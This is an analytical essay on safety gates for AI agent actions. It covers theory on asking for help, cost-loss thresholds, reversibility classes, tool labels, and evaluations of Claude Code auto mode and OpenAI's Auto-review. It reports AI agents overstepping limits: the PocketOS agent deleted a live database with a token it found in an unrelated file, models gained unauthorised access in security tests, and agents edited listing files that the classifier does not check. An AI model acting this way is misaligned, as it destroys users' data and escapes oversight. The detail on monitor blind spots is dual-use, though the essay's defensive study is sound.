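An agent with work to do needs to do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their later situation. In the paper's example of the difficulty, an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Without further information, the agent can only guess, and it can't correct a wrong guess.

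Given a mentor, local generalization and a learnable class of policies, the agent's average loss of reward per round goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Its loss is measured against a mentor who began in the same place and avoided disaster, so a disaster still counts against the agent even if it does its best afterwards.

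The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives feedback in every round and adapts it to learn only from the mentor's answers. Adding a rule to ask the mentor in unfamiliar situations protects the agent from catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues then show that any algorithm with such general protection also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each of them.

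### Learning with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor available and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is known to be worthwhile in one familiar situation, and its reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation, so the worst possible loss grows with distance.

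The paper first shows that a learner can't safely try an action once just to see what happens. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, the expected loss from one careless first attempt can also be infinite. This is a problem for many standard learning algorithms, which begin by trying every action at least once.

Caution doesn't solve the problem if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000 and $L = 1$. In one possible world, each action earns 1, and in the other, each action loses 999. The agent can't tell which world it is in without acting, but a single action loses 999 in the bad world, and never acting misses out on 1,000 in the good one. If both worlds are equally likely, the expected regret is at least about 500 whatever the agent does. More rounds don't help, because in the theorem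 the distance grows with the number of rounds. Safe exploration is impossible under these conditions, because the agent can learn which world it is in only by risking about as much as it could ever gain.

When most inputs are closer to the familiar one, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn safely in a limited sense. It draws a trusted region around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds, which limits the harm from each mistake. For any fixed source of inputs, the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

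The algorithm still learns from real mistakes, so it suits losses that are bad but tolerable. It also requires a known $L$, which for a new hosting platform would mean knowing how quickly the danger can grow as the platform becomes less familiar. Finally, it assumes that abstaining is safe, but an agent that has moved half of a live database to a new volume may do as much damage by stopping as by continuing.

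## Setting the rule that allows, blocks or escalates an action

A gate needs a threshold to turn a forecast into a decision, and the threshold depends on what mistakes and interruptions cost. Suppose an action causes harm with probability $p$, the harm costs $L$, and asking a reviewer costs $c$. If the gate allows the action, the expected loss is $pL$. If the gate asks a reviewer who always catches harm, the cost is $c$. Acting without asking is therefore cheaper when

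$$pL < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{c}{L}.$$

An agent should act without review only when the chance of harm is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of the harm, a fraction weather forecasters call the cost-loss ratio. If a review costs 5 dollars and the harm would cost 50,000 dollars, the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

If a reviewer catches only a share $r$ of harmful actions, the average loss from asking is $c + (1-r)pL$, and the threshold becomes $c/(rL)$. In one experiment, human reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions. At that rate, the threshold rises to about 7 in 10,000 because asking prevents less harm, even though the action is no safer.

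Blocking is the third option. Suppose a harmless action is worth 100 dollars, a blocked one is worth nothing, and the reviewer approves every harmless action. The cheapest choice then depends on the chance of harm as follows:

| Share of harmful actions the reviewer catches | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 95% | Above 95% |
| 13.6% | Below 7 in 10,000 | 7 to 22 in 10,000 | Above 22 in 10,000 |

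With a weak reviewer, escalating is the best choice only in a narrow range of cases, so the gate should block many actions that it would escalate if the reviewer were better.

The rule changes again if whoever is asked for help takes over the task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable but still fallible senior agent. At the last step, the junior should hand over the task only if its chance of failure exceeds the senior's by more than $c/L$. In the example, if the senior fails 1% of the time, the junior should keep any task that it has less than a 1.01% chance of failing.

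### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a system gives an action slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm when the true chance is 1 in 100. The gate allows the action, which saves a 5-dollar review but carries an expected loss of 500 dollars. Overestimating the risk of a harmless action wastes only the cost of the review. This difference is a reason to round doubtful risk forecasts up, although the cost of thousands of needless reviews also adds up.

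A system can rank actions perfectly by risk, with an AUROC of 1, and still allow every dangerous one because all its forecasts fall below the threshold. A developer could instead escalate the 5% of actions ranked riskiest, whatever their stated probabilities. That works while about 5% of actions are dangerous, but if the agent moves to a platform where half of them are, the rule will miss most of the dangerous ones.

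Recalibrating on past cases fixes the error if actions with the same forecast are still as risky as they were. If 200,000 past actions had a forecast of 1 in 10,000 and 2,000 of them caused damage, the developer can replace that forecast with 1 in 100. But by the rule of three, confirming that the true risk for a given forecast is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without harm, and an unfamiliar platform has no past cases.

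A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for every kind of task. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

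The models also differed in how cautious they were. When the researchers told them a prediction's likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time at 53%, while four other models still did so at more than 90%. Neither size nor design predicted how cautious a model was, so a developer has to measure caution for each model.

Models can learn to calculate the expected cost of acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out this cost before deciding, and it then made almost no errors, even on a kind of task left out of its training. When they stopped telling it how accurate its predictions were, it made up accuracy figures, which lowered its share of correct decisions to about 84%. An ordinary program can do this calculation too, so in a new situation a gate mainly lacks a trustworthy probability.

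### Gating on confidence or on effects

A gate can base its decision on what an action could do if it went wrong, instead of on such a probability. It then stops every irreversible action, however confident the agent is.

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches in a system that saves time by guessing an agent's next tool call. The system finds a similar past request and can run the old call before the language model has finished writing the new one. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the result, but it can't take back an email or a payment.

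They simulated streams of 400 calls in which 45% involved tools with irreversible effects. The confidence gate ran such a call early only if the new request was similar enough to the old one. The effect gate never ran one early. These are averages over five streams:

| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Calls run early without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Confidence gate | 40 | 244 |
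| Effect gate | 0 | 214 |

The result of zero follows from the rule, so the experiment mainly measures how much the rule delays correct actions. The effect gate postponed about 41 correct irreversible calls per stream until the model had confirmed them.

The confidence gate failed because a request can closely resemble an earlier one and still concern a different account or file. On real benchmark requests, wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995, where 1 means identical, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of them. A higher threshold might have stopped them all, but nobody could have known the right value in advance.

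The result is narrower than "no irreversible mistakes", because the effect gate waits only for the model to confirm the call. If the model wrongly confirms a call that deletes a live database, the gate will allow it. An effect gate applied to an agent's own decisions has to wait for a check from outside the model.

### Classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. The examples here apply its definitions to a hosting platform.

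| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | List the volumes | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Rent a server that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
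| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who has access to the database | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it | Delete the only copy of the data | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action whose effects are unknown counts as R4. An action counts as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of deleted records might meet the first condition but not the second.

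Developers can often move an action to a safer class by first saving a copy of the current state, though a copy cannot undo a disclosure. The system must confirm that the copy exists before it acts. If copying fails, the action keeps its original class.

A reliable copy also reduces the number of trials needed to support a forecast, so reversibility helps most where forecasts are weakest. Suppose the copy reduces the worst outcome from a loss of 50,000 dollars to a 200-dollar interruption. The threshold $c/L$ then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40, and about 120 harmless trials can support a forecast that low, compared with 30,000 for the original threshold.

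Choosing the class still takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. These ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases and were more cautious in 67. Many of the disagreements were about who might see a change or who would have to reverse it.

### Searching for an action that undoes the first

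A gate can search for a way to reverse an action instead of looking up the action's fixed class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handwritten list of which tools reverse which others. The relations fall into five tiers: exact reversal, reversal under a stated condition, partial compensation, use of something irreplaceable, and effects on the outside world.

When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal's score is the list author's confidence in it, and a partial reversal scores less. The last two tiers score 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one with steps scoring 0.99, 0.95 and 0 scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80. It doesn't test the reversal by running it.

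Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models as agents. With the gate, the average reward for completing tasks correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two that had done best without the gate. For the shop, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. The gate often blocked the shop's returns and exchanges, which customers may have requested.

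The search for a reversal may not have caused the airline gains. In a further test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed all but the first tier of relations. The airline had no tools in that tier, so the gate blocked nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues also caution that reward doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR gives a reviewer a concrete recovery plan to inspect, but its results don't show that it is better than a gate that simply blocks changes.

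### Labels that describe what tools do

An effect gate relies on information about each tool's effects. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's provider attach four labels. These indicate whether the tool only reads data, makes destructive changes, is safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. An unlabelled tool counts as destructive, unsafe to call repeatedly and interacting with the outside world.

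These labels are only advisory. A dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Programs must therefore treat the labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted provider, and firm guarantees have to come from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

Labels are often missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that 26% of 98,291 tools had none, but one publisher had supplied 45% of the full set and labelled all of its tools. Only 12.9% of the full set had an applicable label stating whether their changes were destructive, partly because the label doesn't apply to read-only tools, which made up more than half of the total.

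Providers can also describe their tools incorrectly. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that the description didn't match the code in 9.93% of tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools with their own draft classes and found 118 differences. In 20 cases, a gate following the labels would have skipped an approval that the draft classes required, and in 41 cases it would have required an approval that the draft classes didn't.

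Most software that runs agents doesn't use the labels cautiously anyway. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. They also estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. When they paired 25 of the applications with a sample of destructive tools, nothing enforced a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs.

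If every application asked the user unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools labelled as safe. The true share is probably larger, because the sample came from an automatic search that missed most destructive tools. But among tools that the search had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

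#### Can an agent learn to respect effects?

An agent that knew what its tools do might ask at the right moments by itself. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this in October 2026 with small language models in a simulated office. Every tool had one of four effects, and each effect came with a rule:

- **Pure:** the tool only calculates. The agent shouldn't call it for something it already knows.
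- **Read:** the tool looks something up. The agent shouldn't repeat the call unless something has changed.
- **Write:** the tool makes a change that someone can correct. The agent must first read what it is about to change.
- **Destructive:** the tool deletes data, contacts people or moves money. The agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm.

A program checked every run against these rules. Training on correct examples raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of office task. Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, while the first trained version made none.

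The researchers then tested the model with an online shop's tools, which it had never seen. Its success rate on 547 tasks rose from 74% before training to 83% after it, but the number of destructive calls it made without asking first, such as payments, cancellations and refunds, rose from 7 to 24.

The training material gave the rules in words but not the effect of each tool, so the model apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools. Another version was trained with the effects written into the tool descriptions and some office tools given different names. It made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop, which is not clearly better than the first version's 24 and is still more than before training. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls after training, while their success rates in the shop rose by 26 to 41 percentage points. Larger models may generalise better,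 but a developer shouldn't rely on a habit learned with familiar tools. A separate program that reads the effect and enforces the rule doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

### Harmless steps and changing circumstances

Even correct labels describe only one call at a time. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a 1,500-euro travel budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A reviewer asked about the flight alone would have seen a price well within budget. Getting price quotes first, or making bookings that expire unless confirmed, would have revealed the problem before the agent spent anything.

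Read-only steps can also cause harm in combination. An agent may read private messages and then open a web page whose address contains text from them, which sends that text to the page's owner. Once the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The gate was tested on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which the harmful action could be identified. It would have requested approval before all 29 harmful actions, while a rule that requested approval before every write would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 requests and the simpler rule 1,895. The gate would have caught the 11 additional actions because it treats web visits as a possible way for data to leave. The recordings can't show whether a user would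 have refused the requests.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when and where it happens. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file from a saved copy worked perfectly if nobody had changed the file since, but erased a colleague's work if they had edited it. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. A safer procedure checks for later changes and leaves any conflicts for a person to resolve.

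Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A single label for "close tab" therefore can't be right in every browser. The same is true of "delete volume", which worked differently in Railway's dashboard and its programming interface.

### Deleting an unfamiliar volume

These rules can be combined for the agent that proposes to delete a storage volume on a platform it has never used. It forecasts a 2% chance of permanently losing live data and an 8% chance of a reversible outage. If losing the data would cost 50,000 dollars and the outage 200 dollars, the expected loss is 1,016 dollars. The agent must not delete the volume on its own authority, even if the true chance of permanent loss is 100 times lower than it forecasts.

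1. **Look up the effect.** The agent reads the platform's documentation on deletion through the interface it is about to use. If the documentation says that the deletion is final, or doesn't say, the action is R4. The agent also looks for a list of the programs connected to the volume, because the name "test" proves nothing.

2. **Make it reversible.** The agent copies the volume to storage that the deletion can't affect, and confirms that it has permission to restore the copy. If programs are still writing to the volume, the copy soon becomes out of date, so the agent must not count the deletion as R1.

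3. **Test on a copy.** The agent creates a worthless volume, backs it up, deletes it and tries to restore it. One trial can reveal a fixed rule of the platform, such as that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. The agent then restores the copy of the real volume under a new name and compares the records. Neither test shows whether live software uses the original.

4. **Ask.** The agent gives a person the results of these checks and the one question it couldn't answer.

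Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of failing when needed. The expected cost of permanent loss falls from 1,000 dollars to 10. Most cases that would have ended in permanent loss now end in an outage, which raises the chance of an outage to about 10% and the expected cost of outages to 20 dollars. The total expected cost is about 30 dollars. If the true chance of losing live data without a copy were 20% instead of 2%, the total would be about 156 dollars, compared with more than 10,000 without the copy. The copy greatly reduces the damage from a wrong forecast, even if the forecast is no more accurate.

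A review costs 5 dollars, so the agent should ask for one if the reviewer would catch more than a sixth of the 30 dollars of harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6% would save only about 4 dollars. The agent should therefore ask whoever runs the live software whether it uses this volume, rather than asking an arbitrary colleague to approve a command. The theorems on asking for help likewise assume a mentor who knows the right action. If nobody knows whether the volume is in use, the agent can leave it where it is, which costs the storage fee.

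## How automatic checks on risky actions perform in use

Some AI companies already let an automatic gate decide whether an agent's commands may run. The gate with the most published data is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked its user before every command or file change, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions would start in it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

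### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search always run. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Everything else, including shell commands and deletions on outside platforms, goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.

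The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

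When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do its task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier gives a verdict instead of a probability, so people can measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate but not its calibration. For the same reason, a company can't set it to block every action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The company can only edit the written rules, which list trusted systems, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions.

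### Results on real actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The sample is also small, so even if it were random, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

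The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions. If a false alarm costs 5 dollars and a miss costs 50,000, the figures used earlier for a review and a lost database, the second stage saves about 40 cents per harmless action and loses 5,200 dollars per dangerous one. It is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 13,000 actions are dangerous. In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes just one retry, which costs much less than 5 dollars and strengthens the case for a stricter gate.

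In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent may then overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission without checking whether it covers an action with such wide effects. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Better forecasts of consequences would therefore not have prevented most of these misses.

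Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests, and arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

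For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

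The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so easier cases can't explain the gap between them, and it is far too large to be chance. The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

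The two checks tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. Requiring one of these testers to approve each command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not apply well to real work. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and a developer with a live database at stake might check more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary-looking deletions whose danger depends on a hidden fact. Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product, and the study omits how many different commands it used and how often the testers refused harmless ones.

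In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, and the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may pay more attention when asked once about a whole plan than when asked repeatedly about single commands.

#### Sessions in real use

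Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

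These sessions involved real work and real stakes, which the tester study lacked. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so this comparison is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm than the tester study is.

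One of Anthropic's customer examples is even weaker evidence, because false alarms alone could explain it. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the gate is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.996^{25}$).

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

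The highest published miss rate for auto mode is 81%, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested the April version. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of administration work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names. They counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything the request did not authorise.

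Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| File edits, which the classifier never checks | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Part of the high miss rate comes from the tier that skips the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files instead. In a real project, such a list may control live systems, and restoring an earlier version won't necessarily undo what those systems have done in the meantime. One of the four tasks, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate is still 64%.

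The classifier did badly even on the actions it judged. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so its verdicts didn't help distinguish them. Retries explain some of the false alarms, since a blocked command was counted again each time the agent repeated it. But the main difficulty is that Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the difference between them is often who owns a job or which jobs exist. The agent could look this up, but the classifier doesn't receive the results.

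The 17% comes from Anthropic's 52 cases, which were actions that people had recognised as overreach during ordinary work. The 81% comes from requests that Ji and colleagues deliberately built at the edge of what a user had authorised, and they warn against treating it as an estimate for normal use. Work on an unfamiliar platform may be closer to their test than to routine coding, because the agent is more likely to be unsure which resource is which.

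The labels are also uncertain, because a language model decided which actions were unsafe. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The gate's benefit was also small in this test. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of about four tasks. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, so the current version might do better.

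### Harm that the command doesn't show

Sometimes a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. For example, "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested gates on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. They ran auto mode with a different agent and with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so their results are about the design of auto mode, not the model Anthropic uses.

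With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks still resulted in harm. In one, the user asked for a database update, auto mode allowed the command, and the tool deleted three tables. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own gate, Caper, and kept the same agent and approving model. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a list of what changed. This reduced the harm rate to 6.9%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the rate fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

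Observing an action's effects mainly reduced false alarms. In Wu and colleagues' own test software, an approving model that only predicted the effects prevented about as much harm as one that was shown them, but it blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks instead of 1.0%. Caper can't observe effects outside the isolated copy in advance, because a trial run there would cause the harm it is meant to detect.

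### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI has a similar gate, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and cuts off the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

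Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI employees had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if the employees were right to approve those requests, and the study with 1,053 testers gives some reason to doubt that they were. Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach, which OpenAI generated because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Anthropic's 17% comes from real cases, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which gate is better.

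Like auto mode, Auto-review doesn't check changes to files in the project folder. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that it doesn't guarantee security. Its design does reduce reliance on the gate's judgement, because the sandbox limits the damage from more than nine in ten actions without anyone having to predict their effects.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Cursor on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on the hosting platform Railway. It used an access token (a password for programs) it had found in an unrelated file. Crane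 had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions anywhere in the account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments used the same volume or reading Railway's documentation. A language model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of what led to its action, but this one fits the sequence of events. The agent never stated a probability, so nobody can tell how confident it was. Anthropic describes four more cases of Claude models reaching real systems they weren't meant to touch. In these incidents, found in records of security tests, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

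The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data and, as far as Crane could see, all of Railway's backups of the volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Whether a forecast counts as correct therefore depends on when the outcome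 is checked. Someone scoring a forecast of "permanent loss" on Saturday would probably have marked it correct, but by Monday evening the event had proved to be a long and costly outage.

#### Which check would have caught it

The most direct check was to look up which environments used the volume. The lookup would have changed nothing on the platform and would have shown that the guess the action depended on was wrong.

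Reading the documentation would have corrected a different part of the forecast, about whether the deletion could be reversed. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support forum thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April, an employee quoted the documentation's warning about deletions through the programming interface: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." An agent that had read this would have known to treat the deletion as irreversible, but it still wouldn't have known whose data the volume held. Under the reversibility rules described earlier, an irreversible deletion requires a person's authorisation.

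A trial run like Caper's would have helped less. The deletion was a request to Railway, a remote platform, so a trial in an isolated copy of the workspace could have shown the attempt to contact Railway but not the loss of the database.

Two other safeguards don't depend on the agent's beliefs about the volume. One is a token that works only for the task at hand. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited this way. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes the process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. A request to delete a live volume would have failed with a token restricted to staging.

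The other is a gate that checks whether the user authorised the action. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, but nothing enforced this. The agent was running in Cursor, so auto mode wasn't involved, but auto mode's rules treat anything an agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised. They also cover agents that look for credentials they weren't given. A classifier that followed these rules would have had grounds to block the deletion without information about what was on the volume.
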